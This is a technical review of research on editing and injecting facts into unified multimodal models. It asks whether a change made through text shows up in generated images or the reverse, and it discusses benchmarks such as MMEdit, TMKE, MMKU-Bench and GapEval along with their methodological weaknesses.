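# Knowledge editing and injection in multimodal models: does a change made on one side reach the other modality?

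## What it means for a change to cross from one modality to the other

A unified multimodal model is a single AI model that both answers questions in text and generates images. Like other large models, it holds many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers may later want to correct or add a fact without retraining the whole model. Researchers have well-developed methods for doing this in text-only models. Unified models pose an extra problem, because a change made through text may not show up in the images, or the reverse.

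*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an apple. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it completes the sentence "The color of the apple is" with "blue". The model should then also answer "blue" when a user asks what color apples are, and draw a blue apple from a prompt that mentions no color, such as "a studio photo of an apple". It should also answer "blue" when a user supplies a black-and-white photograph of an apple and asks what color the fruit probably was. If the photograph is in color and shows a red apple, the right answer is still "red", because the user is asking about the picture and not about apples in general. An engineer who checks only the sentence completion could easily release a model that still draws red apples.

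### The terms

In this literature, understanding means the ability to answer in text, with or without an input image, and generation means the ability to produce an image from a text prompt. The question about apples and the question about the photograph both test understanding, while the request for a drawing tests generation. A vision-language model has only understanding, because it takes in images and text but answers only in text.

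Knowledge editing replaces a fact the model already holds with a different one, for example by changing an apple's color from red to blue. Gao and colleagues write an edit as a function F that takes the old weights θ and a piece of knowledge k and returns new weights, θ′ = F(θ, k). The new model should respond differently to prompts that test k and, ideally, just as before to all others. Researchers usually check whether the model gives the new fact when prompted directly and in paraphrase, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. Asking the model to draw the apple is an extreme paraphrase test, because the request shares almost nothing with the edited sentence except the word "apple".

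Knowledge injection adds a fact or concept the model did not hold before. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) injected the looks and favorite fruits of invented people. Pretraining data are unlikely to contain such people, so a right answer must come from the injection or from luck. Failed injections also differ from failed edits. If a model goes on drawing red apples after an edit, the old fact has persisted. An injection replaces no old fact, so when it fails, the model is more likely to draw an arbitrary fruit.

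The trained side is the ability through which the engineer made the change, and the untrained side is the ability that received no training on it. Transfer means that the change shows up on the untrained side. In the apple example, the trained side is understanding, and drawing a blue apple would be transfer. The experiment can also be run the other way, by training the model to draw blue apples and then asking it in text what color apples are. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows both directions by treating a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in which the subject and the object can each be a text or an image. The same pair of word and picture can then be used to ask the model what the picture shows or to have it draw what the word names.

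Fine-tuning makes the change by continuing the model's training on a small set of examples that contain the new fact. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to those weights. A parameter editor, such as MEMIT, computes a small, targeted weight change to alter the fact.

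### How words reach the picture

What could carry "blue" from the sentence to the drawing depends on the model's design, and designs differ a good deal.

Most of them use diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps, and at each step it also takes in the conditioning signal, which is the internal representation of the prompt. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, give the training rule for a common variant, flow matching. Training mixes the representation x₁ of a real image with noise x₀ to get

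xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀,

where t runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to image, given xₜ, t and the conditioning signal. If the apples in the training images are mostly red, a conditioning signal for "apple" comes to push the noise toward red. Where the generator is a separate network, a text edit can alter the drawing only by altering that signal.

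*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates images without diffusion. A tokenizer turns each image into codes from a list of 16,384, and a transformer predicts the codes one after another, much as it predicts words. An image of an apple at the model's resolution of 384 by 384 pixels takes 576 codes, one for each 16-by-16 patch. The same layers that complete the sentence about apples also predict these codes. Some components are separate, however. Images that a user supplies go through a different encoder from the one for images the model is producing, and the image codes have their own prediction head, the last component, which turns the transformer's output into a choice of code. *Show-o* (2024) describes another single-transformer model, which hides some of the image codes and predicts them from the rest.

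Qwen-Image keeps its two parts more separate. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the prompt, and its last layer's hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token) condition a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters. The vision-language model is frozen, so training the diffusion transformer does not change it. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a newer vision-language model. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), which studies the image-editing version of Qwen-Image, states that the vision-language model processes the input in a single forward pass. It generates no text, so nothing in the ordinary procedure makes it spell out "blue" before image generation starts.

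In *OmniGen2*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise pass the final-layer hidden states of the text tokens straight to a diffusion transformer, and they freeze the language side for most of the training. Ovis-U1 differs on both counts. Its developers trained the language model on both understanding and generation data (*Ovis-U1 Technical Report*, 2025). According to Gao and colleagues, the model joins the hidden states of the last two layers into 4,096 numbers per token, which a linear projection reduces to 1,536 for the generator.

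BLIP3-o appends learned query tokens to the prompt. As these tokens pass through the language model's layers, they gather the information the generator needs from the preceding words. Only the queries' hidden states condition the generator. The 4-billion-parameter version uses 64 queries regardless of prompt length. Wu and colleagues criticize this as an information bottleneck and give it as their reason for passing the full sequence to the generator.

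*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents BAGEL, a model designed to avoid such a narrow point. BAGEL is one transformer with two complete sets of weights, 14 billion parameters in total, of which 7 billion are active at a time. One set processes text and the images that a user asks about. The other processes the image representations used in diffusion. The two sets interact at every layer through self-attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from others. When BAGEL generates a picture of an apple, the unfinished image can therefore use information from the word "apple" at every layer, although the model generates the image with different weights from those it uses to answer questions.

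### Should anyone expect transfer?

In all of these designs, the prompt for a picture passes through weights that also answer text questions, so an edit that changes how those weights process "apple" could well change the conditioning signal too. Developers of unified models count on a similar effect. In the BLIP3-o report, Chen and colleagues give the chance to inherit a language model's knowledge as a main reason for joining the two abilities, and they note that their model can handle the prompt "An animal with a long nose" without anyone rewriting it first. If a fact learned in pretraining can affect a picture, a fact added later by editing might do so too.

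One explanation for why a text edit may not reach images is that the training doesn't require it to. When an engineer trains a model on text saying that apples are blue, the training only reduces the error in predicting the next word. Any weight change that produces "blue" at the end of the sentence will do, including one that barely changes how the model represents "apple" in "a studio photo of an apple". Knowledge from pretraining is more likely to reach images because the image generator was trained at length on the hidden states that carry it, but has had no training on hidden states that carry the edit.

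The generator also holds, in effect, a second copy of the old fact. Its own weights link apples to red because of the apples in its training images, and a text edit to a separate language model does not change them. Gao and colleagues count these visual priors among the obstacles to an edit. Some design choices may help a little. For example, Qwen-Image wraps each text-to-image prompt in an instruction to describe attributes of the image such as color, quantity and shape, which might add color information to the hidden states even though the model never writes the description.

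A model's architecture can determine whether a change on the image side could affect its text answers. If an engineer fine-tunes only Qwen-Image's diffusion transformer on blue apples, the text answers cannot change, because the diffusion transformer takes no part in producing them. A test that found no transfer would only confirm what the architecture already guarantees. In Janus-Pro, training on images can change the same layers that produce text answers. In BAGEL, it can change the understanding weights through the shared attention, if the engineer leaves those weights trainable.

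Sharing weights does not guarantee that a model uses the same facts for text and images, though. Deng and colleagues compared designs on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found that two full sets of weights learned better than one common set, most clearly for image generation. They suggest that the two objectives may pull the weights toward different regions. *UniHetero* (2025) reports that dividing the parameters by task protects each ability but limits how far the two can merge. Even a model with one common set might store what it knows about apples in text largely separately from what it knows about apples in pictures.

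So this question needs experiments, and the general evidence is mixed. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that understanding and generation help each other only under some conditions. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that training on images alone let models answer text questions about some new facts, but their initial answers left out much of what they could draw.

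### Why a model might fail the test

Wang and colleagues reason that a change should propagate if knowledge is shared and stay local if it is isolated. A red apple doesn't by itself prove that knowledge is isolated, because it could have other causes.

A change may fail to reach the other modality because the model never learned the fact. For example, it may complete one sentence with "blue" but answer "red" to any other wording, which leaves little to transfer. Niu and colleagues check for this by questioning the model in text after each training run. They count a run as successful only if the model answers every question about the injected attributes correctly. Gao and colleagues use a looser criterion and count a text edit as successful if the model's most likely next token matches the first token of the new answer. They separately measure whether the model states the new fact when prompted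 to reason before drawing.

In the strict sense, transfer fails only when the model has learned the fact but the change does not reach the other modality. For example, the model gives the right text answers however the question is worded and is able to draw blue apples, but it still draws apples red.

The fact may also have crossed over even though the model cannot draw it. A blue apple is easy to draw, but the edits that Gao and colleagues tested include changes of shape, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. Putting the fact in the prompt is an obvious control. If a model cannot draw a cube-shaped watermelon when the prompt explicitly asks for one, its failure to draw one after an edit is no evidence about transfer. Niu and colleagues took a similar precaution in a test where the model had to work out a sum and draw that many objects. They kept every result below seven so that difficulty drawing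 many objects would not be mistaken for difficulty with arithmetic. Text answers have an equivalent problem with phrasing. A model that has learned a new pattern from pictures may lack the words to describe it, and a multiple-choice question can help there.

These causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. If some trace of "blue" reaches the generator but is too weak to override its tendency to draw apples red, it is unclear whether the fact has crossed. An indirect prompt, such as a request for a bowl of apple sauce, also requires the model to infer that the sauce is blue. Niu and colleagues treat a failure to make that inference as distinct from both a missing fact and a failure to transfer.

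### Lucky guesses and fallible judges

Successes also need checking, because the model might have drawn the same image without the edit. An unedited model will hardly ever draw a blue apple, so a blue apple is strong evidence that the edit reached the images. But if the injected fact is that a fictional person is a woman, and the model draws men and women equally often, half the portraits will be right by chance. Running the same prompts through the unedited model gives a baseline for how often this happens.

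For tasks with two possible answers, Niu and colleagues also use pairs of prompts that state the same rules but call for different objects, and the model scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing succeeds on half of the single prompts but only a quarter of the pairs, and a model that always draws the same object succeeds on none of the pairs. BAGEL ended up drawing the same object every time after training on the harder versions of the task.

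When there are thousands of images, a second model usually judges whether each image or answer shows the intended fact, such as a blue apple, and its mistakes make the results less accurate. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 200 samples and found 92% agreement. That is respectable, but the figure doesn't separate wrong outputs the judge accepted from correct ones it rejected. If the judge accepted 8% of wrong images, a model with no transfer would score 8%, so a low score may not reflect any real transfer.

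Gao and colleagues give their judge the image together with the statement it must satisfy, and they report no comparison with human raters. A judge that sees the expected answer may be biased toward finding it in the image. Niu and colleagues try to avoid this by having a model first caption the image without seeing the expected answer, then compare the caption with that answer without seeing the image. This removes the hint but adds a new source of error. If the caption mistakes a strawberry for a raspberry, the model will mark a correct image as wrong.

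## Earlier tests on models that read images but do not draw

Researchers first looked for transfer between modalities in vision-language models, where both sides of the comparison test understanding. They trained a model on one form of question, such as text alone, and tested it on the other, such as a question with a photograph.

### Edits made and tested with an image

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark for this, MMEdit, in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* They collected image questions and captions that a model had got wrong, for example by mistaking a barrier for a ladder, and edited models to give the right answer.

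Cheng and colleagues scored each editing method on three measures. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the exact input used for the edit. Generality is the share of cases in which the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded or the image is replaced with another of the same scene. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers the same way as before. They scored locality separately for questions with and without an image, and the two scores can differ greatly. SERAC, for example, stores edits in an external memory and passes a question to a second model when a classifier predicts that an edit applies. On BLIP-2, a vision-language model, SERAC had 99.9% reliability and preserved the answers to all unrelated text-only questions, but to only 2.9% of unrelated questions with an image.

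In the best-known result, Cheng and colleagues edited BLIP-2 with MEND, which uses a trained helper network to turn the gradient from one example into a more contained weight change. Reliability reached 99.4% when they edited the language model, but 65.2% when they edited the module that passes image information to it. They suggest that a change to the language model's last layer alters the answer directly, whereas a change to the vision part alters only the language model's input. They add that facts about different modalities may be stored in separate parameters. But on the same questions, plain fine-tuning reached 61% in the vision part and 58% in the last language layer, so much of the gap may be due to MEND.

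Later work kept these measures. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used MMEdit to test an editing method called UniKE. This method is unrelated to the 2026 benchmark of the same name, which checks text edits in generated pictures. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at edits that had succeeded on the original request. Of these, 28.6% failed on reworded questions or altered images, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and another 2% did both.

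None of these tests measures transfer between modalities, because the edit and the check both use an image with a question. MMEdit includes text-only questions, but only to detect side effects.

### Recognizing the entity and knowing the fact

MMEdit's scores also don't show what an edit has changed. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi and asked which team the person plays for, and it answers "Liverpool". It may have mistaken Messi for Alexis Mac Allister, who plays for Liverpool, or it may have recognized Messi but associated him with the wrong team. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MC-MKE* that, in the first case, an editor could fix the answer by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The model would then answer correctly for the photograph, and earlier benchmarks would count the edit as a success.

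Their benchmark therefore splits a fact about an image into two parts:

(i, e) ×ₑ₌ₛ (s, r, o) = (i, r, o).

Here (i, e) is the recognition of entity e in image i, and (s, r, o) is the text fact: subject, relation, object. When the recognized entity is the subject of the text fact, the two combine into an answer about the image. An engineer can edit any of the three, and each edit should have a consequence elsewhere, which Zhang and colleagues call consistency. For the Messi photograph the edits would look like this:

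| What the engineer edits | The edit | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (i, e) | The person in the photo is Messi, not Mac Allister | Asked for the team of the person in the photo, the model answers "Inter Miami" |
| Text fact (s, r, o) | Messi plays for Inter Miami, not Liverpool | Asked for the team of the person in the photo, the model answers "Inter Miami" |
| Image fact (i, r, o) | The person in the photo plays for Inter Miami, not Liverpool | Asked in words for Messi's team, the model answers "Inter Miami" |

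The image-fact edit is ambiguous because a new answer could mean that the image shows a different person or that the same person has changed teams. Zhang and colleagues include a reason with each edit to show that the fact about the person has changed.

The 2,884 test edits replace answers that the models originally got right from both text and images, so a failure to recognize the subject is unlikely to explain poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues edited two models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. After they fine-tuned the last layer of InstructBLIP's language model on text facts, it gave the new answer 99.5% of the time, and 90.4% when the question used an image instead of a name. For image facts, the figures were 91.7% on the edit itself and 86.5% when tested in words. For recognition edits, they were 98.5% and 9.1%.

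The first two results probably don't show near-perfect transfer. After the text-fact edits, the model kept its old answer to only 4% of unrelated questions. A model that has learned to say "Inter Miami" to almost anything passes the consistency check for a text fact or an image fact, because the right answer is the one it was trained on. It fails after a recognition edit, because it was trained to answer "Messi" and the right answer to the follow-up question is a team. SERAC had the same 90.4% consistency on text facts and a much higher locality of 89.5%, but the higher locality doesn't show that its second model had learned the fact properly. That model was also a language model fine-tuned on the edit, and the classifier kept most unrelated questions away from it.

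Fine-tuning the module that feeds images into MiniGPT-v2's language model was one of the less destructive edits, preserving 74% of unrelated answers. The model learned 99% of the image facts but gave only 24% of the new facts when the question was in text. The architecture may explain much of this gap, since the text questions came with a plain black image, which left the edited module with almost nothing to contribute.

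### Text edits tested with a picture of the subject

*Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer from text to images with more methods. In one example, a text-only edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson. The model then sees a picture of the book and has to say who wrote it. The paper's benchmark, TMKE, has 1,324 test examples, with pictures found through Google search and filtered by hand. It also includes a stricter check on side effects, called stability, which uses the same kind of question about another subject, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

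The results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, are as follows. All figures are percentages of correct answers after a text edit.

| Method | Edited fact, asked in text | Edited fact, asked with an image | Another subject, asked with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |
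| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

ROME is a parameter editor and the predecessor of MEMIT. IKE changes no weights and simply puts the new fact in the prompt.

The fine-tuned model usually gave the edited answer to the image question (middle column), but it often gave that answer for other subjects too (last column). Much of its success with images may therefore come from answering "William Gibson" to questions about authors in general. ROME disturbed other facts less, but more than two thirds of its edits did not carry over to the image question. None of the five methods did well in both columns.

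Fang and colleagues looked inside the model for an explanation. They estimated which neurons mattered for an answer by raising each one from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the answer's probability. They did this for the text question (who wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*?) and for the image question (who wrote the book in the image?), and computed the overlap

M1 = |N_SO ∩ N_IO| / |N_IO|,

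where N_SO is the set of important neurons for the text question and N_IO the set for the image question. Where the overlap was at least 0.15, ROME's edits succeeded on 75.7% of image questions. Where it was 0.05 or less, they succeeded on 1.5%. This fits the split in MC-MKE. A text edit changes the step from the book's title to its author, and that helps only if the image question also goes through that step. The evidence is a correlation, however, and Fang and colleagues did not force the overlap up or down to see whether transfer followed.

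They also report that fine-tuned models relied less than ROME-edited ones on the neurons for recognizing the book, which they take as a sign of a shortcut from the question to the answer. In the low-overlap group the difference was small (2.2% against 2.8%), so the stability scores are better evidence for the shortcut.

Part of the drop from text to images would occur without any edit. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that unedited vision-language models recall about half as many facts when they must rely on an image of an entity instead of its name. ROME's drop from 97.8% to 30.6% is steeper, but the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ.

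Fang and colleagues did not test the reverse direction, from image edits to text questions, because they considered image data too scarce for anyone to want it.

### Invented people, learned from photographs or from descriptions

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested both directions by injecting new knowledge instead of editing old facts. They invented 100 people, each with a name and a fixed set of attributes such as hairstyle, clothing and background. An image generator made portraits of each person, and a language model wrote descriptions in the style of someone describing a friend. They then used LoRA to train the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to name each person from portraits only or from descriptions only. They tested the model on a new portrait and a new description of each person.

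The clearest figures come from models that also learned each person's favorite number. Models that learned names from descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions, but only 35% or 36% of people from portraits. Models that learned names from portraits named everyone correctly from new portraits, and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. Knowledge therefore transferred in both directions, but better from images to text.

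Even the 35% may overstate how much the model had learned about individuals. Wen and colleagues chose each name to suit the person's gender and demographic identity (one of eight). If the people were spread evenly across these groups, a model that had memorized only the names could narrow the options for a portrait to about six and guess right about 16% of the time.

More varied training examples and larger models (12 and 27 billion parameters) raised accuracy in both modalities, but neither changed the rate at which gains in the trained modality carried over to the other. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned from the other modality made no significant difference.

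Extra training in captioning did help. Wen and colleagues added pairs of synthetic portraits and descriptions that closely resembled the training data, and trained the model to describe the portraits. Transfer improved in both directions. Pairs from COCO, a general collection of captioned photographs, gave no similar benefit. The captioning task did not require names, so the extra training probably worked by strengthening the link between how these people look and how the descriptions word it. The need for closely matching pairs is a serious drawback for real edits, because it means preparing image data for the same kind of subject that one had hoped to update through text alone.

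They also tried to overwrite what the models had learned by training them further with a different name for each person. When the new names came through the same modality as the originals, the models forgot the old names to about the same extent for portraits and descriptions. When a model had learned the names from portraits and the new ones came through descriptions, it lost the old names mostly for descriptions and kept most of them for portraits. An old fact can therefore persist even in a model that cannot draw. The result also suggests that an edit's success depends partly on how the model learned the fact, which an engineer working on a large pretrained model usually can't know.

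The tests with favorite numbers also showed that a model can know two steps without reliably chaining them. One model could name a person from a description (100%) and give the number that went with a name (99%), but it gave the right number from a description only 11% of the time. A model that had learned the names from portraits gave the right number from a portrait 65% of the time. A text edit tested with an image requires the same kind of chaining.

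### Updated facts and new facts

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared updates to known facts with the addition of new ones on a much larger scale, using 25,792 items. The updates came from image questions that both InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly. GPT-4o invented a different answer to each, for example moving an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany. The new facts were about entities that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025. Image examples show the subject and refer to it only as "this flower" or "this person", while text examples omit the image and name the subject.

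The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning all the weights. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right phrase.

| Trained with → tested with | InternVL2.5, updates | Qwen2.5-VL, updates | InternVL2.5, new facts | Qwen2.5-VL, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images → images | 35.2 | 38.4 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Images → text | 19.8 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Text → images | 27.6 | 32.2 | 11.7 | 14.7 |

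For updates, training on text alone transferred better to image questions than training on images with text transferred to text questions. Fu and colleagues explain that text changes the knowledge about an entity more directly. The split between recognition and fact shows how this could work. A text example names the animal, so training changes what the model recalls from the name. Both models could already answer the old question from a photograph, so they presumably recognize the animal and can now recall Germany from its name. An image example never mentions the name, so training can link "Germany" to the look of the photograph without changing what the model recalls from the name. In that case, the model doesn't use the new link when a later question gives the name.

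Training with images still gave the highest scores on image questions. Fu and colleagues did not test text-trained models on text questions, so image-trained models may have scored low on text questions partly because those questions were harder.

For new facts, the advantage of text shrank for Qwen2.5-VL and reversed for InternVL2.5. This may be because the model has never seen the person or product, so training on text links the fact to a name but not to an appearance. Images also transferred better than text for Wen and colleagues' invented people, a similar case. The margins in MMKU-Bench are small, however, and the untrained models already guessed about 5% of the new facts correctly.

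After full fine-tuning, both models gave the outdated answer to open questions on only 6% to 9% of the updates, whichever way the training and testing went. Most wrong answers matched neither the old fact nor the new one, such as "South America" for the animal that had moved to Germany. But when Fu and colleagues offered multiple-choice options that included the old answer, the models did worse on updates than on new facts, the opposite of what happened with open questions. The models seem to have kept traces of the old facts, which the options brought out.

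Two other results make the scores harder to interpret. Even with a passage containing the correct fact in the prompt, the models answered only 67% to 69% of the updated image questions correctly, so a perfect score was not a realistic standard. Fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. After the updates, Qwen2.5-VL's score on MME, a broad test of vision-language ability, fell from 1,692 to 394, so some of the missing transfer may be due to this damage. WISE, an editing method designed to limit such damage, preserved the MME score, but only about 6% of answers were correct even when training and testing both used images. Fu and colleagues note that such editors can typically handle no more than about 3,000 edits in a row.

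### Editors for models that only draw

Other researchers edited image generators that cannot answer questions. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced TIME, which can make "a pack of roses" produce blue roses. It replaces the matrices W that translate the prompt for the generator with new ones W′ that minimize Σ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ\*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖². Here cᵢ represents a word in the original prompt, and cᵢ\* represents the same word in "a pack of blue roses". The first term gives the old prompt the effect of the new one, and the second keeps the matrices close to the originals. The edit worked on 88% of images for the edited prompt and 69% for related prompts. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, instead edited one layer of the text encoder so that, for example, its output for "apple" resembled its output for "avocado".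 They reached 98% and 88% on a version of the same test, which shows that changing only the text encoder can alter pictures when the edit targets the representation that the generator receives. DiffQuickFix, the method in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), uses causal tracing to find the layers responsible for a visual attribute, and can remove styles and objects or update facts. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that such tracing worked for early versions of Stable Diffusion but less well for newer generators such as SD-XL. All these methods change pictures, but the models give no text answers to compare with them.

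The vision-language studies have the opposite gap, because their models took images only as input. The studies therefore couldn't test whether learning to draw a blue apple changes what a model says about apples, or detect a model that answers "blue" but draws red. These models answer text questions and image questions through the same final layers, so fine-tuning the last layer can put "William Gibson" into both answers without changing much else. The same edit might have no effect on a drawing, which also depends on an image generator.

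## Training one side and testing both: the GapEval experiments

If a model can draw, researchers can compare its text answers with its pictures. Wang and colleagues presented such a comparison at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They first built a benchmark, GapEval, to measure how often existing models can answer the same question both in text and with a picture. They then fine-tuned three models on one side and tested both.

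### The benchmark and its gap score

GapEval has 646 questions, each with a text version and an image version that share an answer. One question describes an American regionalist's painting of a stern farmer and his daughter, and the model has to name *American Gothic* or draw it. Other questions test counting, reasoning and following instructions. In a counting question, the model might see three ducks and two birds and have to describe or draw two ducks and three birds. In some puzzles, the model has to circle the right option in an image instead of naming it, which tests image editing as much as reasoning. Wang and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each version of a question, and GPT-5-mini marked them right or wrong against a reference answer.

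The world-knowledge questions are the closest to the facts that an engineer might edit. BAGEL answered 88.17% of them correctly in text, 58.50% in images, and 52.24% in both. Wang and colleagues do not compare the last figure with chance. If success in text were independent of success in images, BAGEL would be right both ways on 0.8817 × 0.5850, or 51.6%, of the questions, which is very close to the observed figure. BAGEL's text answers were right about 89% of the time when its picture was right, and about 87% of the time when its picture was wrong.

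This is weaker evidence for separate knowledge than it looks, because BAGEL's text accuracy is so high that few other results were possible. Given its text and image accuracy, the share it got right both ways had to lie between 46.7% and 58.5%. A model with fully shared knowledge could also get about 51.6% right both ways if most of its wrong pictures came from poor drawing. The pattern doesn't hold for Emu3.5, another unified model, which was right both ways on 47.68%, where independence predicts 35.1%.

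The gap score turns such results into a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for wider gaps. Wang and colleagues estimate an ability θ for each side with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, and compute

G = |θ_text − θ_image| / (1 + |θ_text − θ_image|).

They then adjust G according to how often the model succeeds or fails on both sides at once:

logit(G̃) = logit(G) + 2f − 2s,

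where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), f is the share of questions the model gets wrong both ways, and s is the share it gets right both ways. They chose item response theory to allow for hard questions, but their version has only one difficulty value for all text answers and one for all images, so it can't tell a hard question from an easy one.

The adjustment also makes the score hard to interpret as a gap. Suppose two models both have G = 0.5. The first is right both ways on half the questions and never wrong both ways, while the second is wrong both ways on half and never right both ways. The first gets a final score of 27 and the second gets 73, although the difference between the two abilities is the same in each model. Better models therefore tend to get lower gap scores. This may explain part of the strong correlation that Wang and colleagues found between low gap scores and good results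 on GIR-Bench, a benchmark that requires both abilities together.

GPT-Image-1 had the lowest gap score (50.6) and OmniGen2 the highest (89.7), with BAGEL at 71.5. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3 Flash barely changed the order. But in the paper's sample outputs, GPT-5-mini wrote the GPT family's text answers and GPT-Image-1 made its pictures. If the scores were produced the same way, the lowest one came from two models, and a low gap doesn't prove that one set of weights holds the knowledge for both tasks.

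A high gap doesn't prove the opposite either. *TorchUMM* (2026), which presents a codebase for evaluating unified models, measures alignment by how much closer a model's internal representation of a text is to its matching image than to other images. OmniGen2, the model with the widest gap in its answers, scored 0.126, well above two models with more unified designs, Show-o2 (0.030) and MMaDA (0.019).

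Wang and colleagues also argue against unification on the grounds that OmniGen2 performs worse than FLUX.1-dev, the image generator they describe as its backbone. According to Wu and colleagues, however, OmniGen2's diffusion transformer started from random weights, and OmniGen2 took only its image-compression component from Flux. The comparison therefore doesn't show that joining a generator to a language model made that generator worse.

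### Changing one side

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence because the researcher knows which side received the new information. Wang and colleagues used Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, and prepared one dataset for editing knowledge and another for injecting it.

The edits swapped the names within about 50 pairs of common objects, such as boat and car or camera and microwave. The text examples show a picture of one object and give the other's name as the right answer. The image examples pair a prompt for one object with a picture of the other. Qwen-Image generated the pictures.

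For the injections, Wang and colleagues started with about 2,000 little-known landmarks, people and organisms and collected at least ten photographs of each. They asked the models to identify each one from five photographs and to draw it from its name, then kept the roughly 100 that the models failed on. In both datasets, each object had ten text examples, half of them multiple-choice, and ten image examples, half with detailed captions and half with short ones. They reserved 20% of the data for testing.

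One edit in the paper turns a microwave oven into a rice cooker. The table applies the overall pattern of results to this edit.

| | Shown a microwave and asked what it is | Asked to draw a microwave oven |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in text** | Answers "rice cooker" (new) | Draws a microwave (old) |
| **Trained in images** | Answers "microwave oven" (old) | Draws a rice cooker (new) |

With full transfer, all four cells would contain the rice cooker. But training in text raised the text scores for edits to 0.62 in BAGEL and 0.56 in OmniGen2 and left their image scores "nearly unchanged". Training in images raised Show-o's image score to 0.89, with little effect on its text answers. The gap was milder for injections, where training on one side had some effect on the other, but not much.

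### Old facts and new contradictions

Before the microwave edit, the model's answers and pictures agreed. After training in text alone, it still draws a microwave when a user asks for one. If the user then shows the model that drawing and asks what the object is, it should answer "rice cooker". Wang and colleagues describe this as outdated knowledge that persists.

An injection can create a contradiction. Suppose a model can neither recognize nor draw a little-known lighthouse. Its two sides are consistent, because neither has the knowledge. After training in text, the model can name the lighthouse in a photograph, but it draws some other lighthouse when a user asks for a picture of it by name. It may then fail to recognize its own drawing as the requested lighthouse.

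Some of the contradictions may have existed before the injection. According to the paper, the filter kept objects that the models failed to recognize "or" generate, so it could have kept a person whom a model already recognized but couldn't draw. Scoring recognition and generation separately for each object before training would show how many contradictions the injection caused.

The scores also don't directly measure how often the old fact persists. Under its instructions, the judge marks an edited picture wrong if it shows the wrong object or is chaotic or unclear. A low image score after text training could therefore come from a model that still draws microwaves or from one that now draws badly. Counting the microwaves among the wrong pictures would separate these two problems. The distinction mattered in Fu and colleagues' vision-language experiments, where most wrong answers after an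 update matched neither the old fact nor the new one.

### Three models, one clean test

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities rely on distinct representations of knowledge. The three models do not support this equally well.

Wu and colleagues kept OmniGen2's vision-language model frozen for most of the original training. If the fine-tuning on images also left it frozen, the text answers could not have changed. Neither the GapEval paper nor its supplement states which weights the fine-tuning updated. A text edit can still affect the pictures through the hidden states, so OmniGen2's failure in that direction is more informative.

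When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on one ability, it lost the other completely. A model trained on text questions, for example, could no longer generate images. They therefore mixed the edits and injections with BAGEL's standard training data for both tasks, so its training was not purely one-sided. Any ordinary pictures of microwaves in that data, with ordinary captions, would have kept training the image side on the old fact. This may partly explain why BAGEL's pictures did not change.

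The collapse suggests that training BAGEL on text can have a large effect on its images. Deng and colleagues describe the training problems for the two tasks as only "partially decoupled", and damage may spread through the shared attention more easily than a particular fact does. But Wang and colleagues blame constraints in BAGEL's official implementation, so the collapse may have a more mundane cause.

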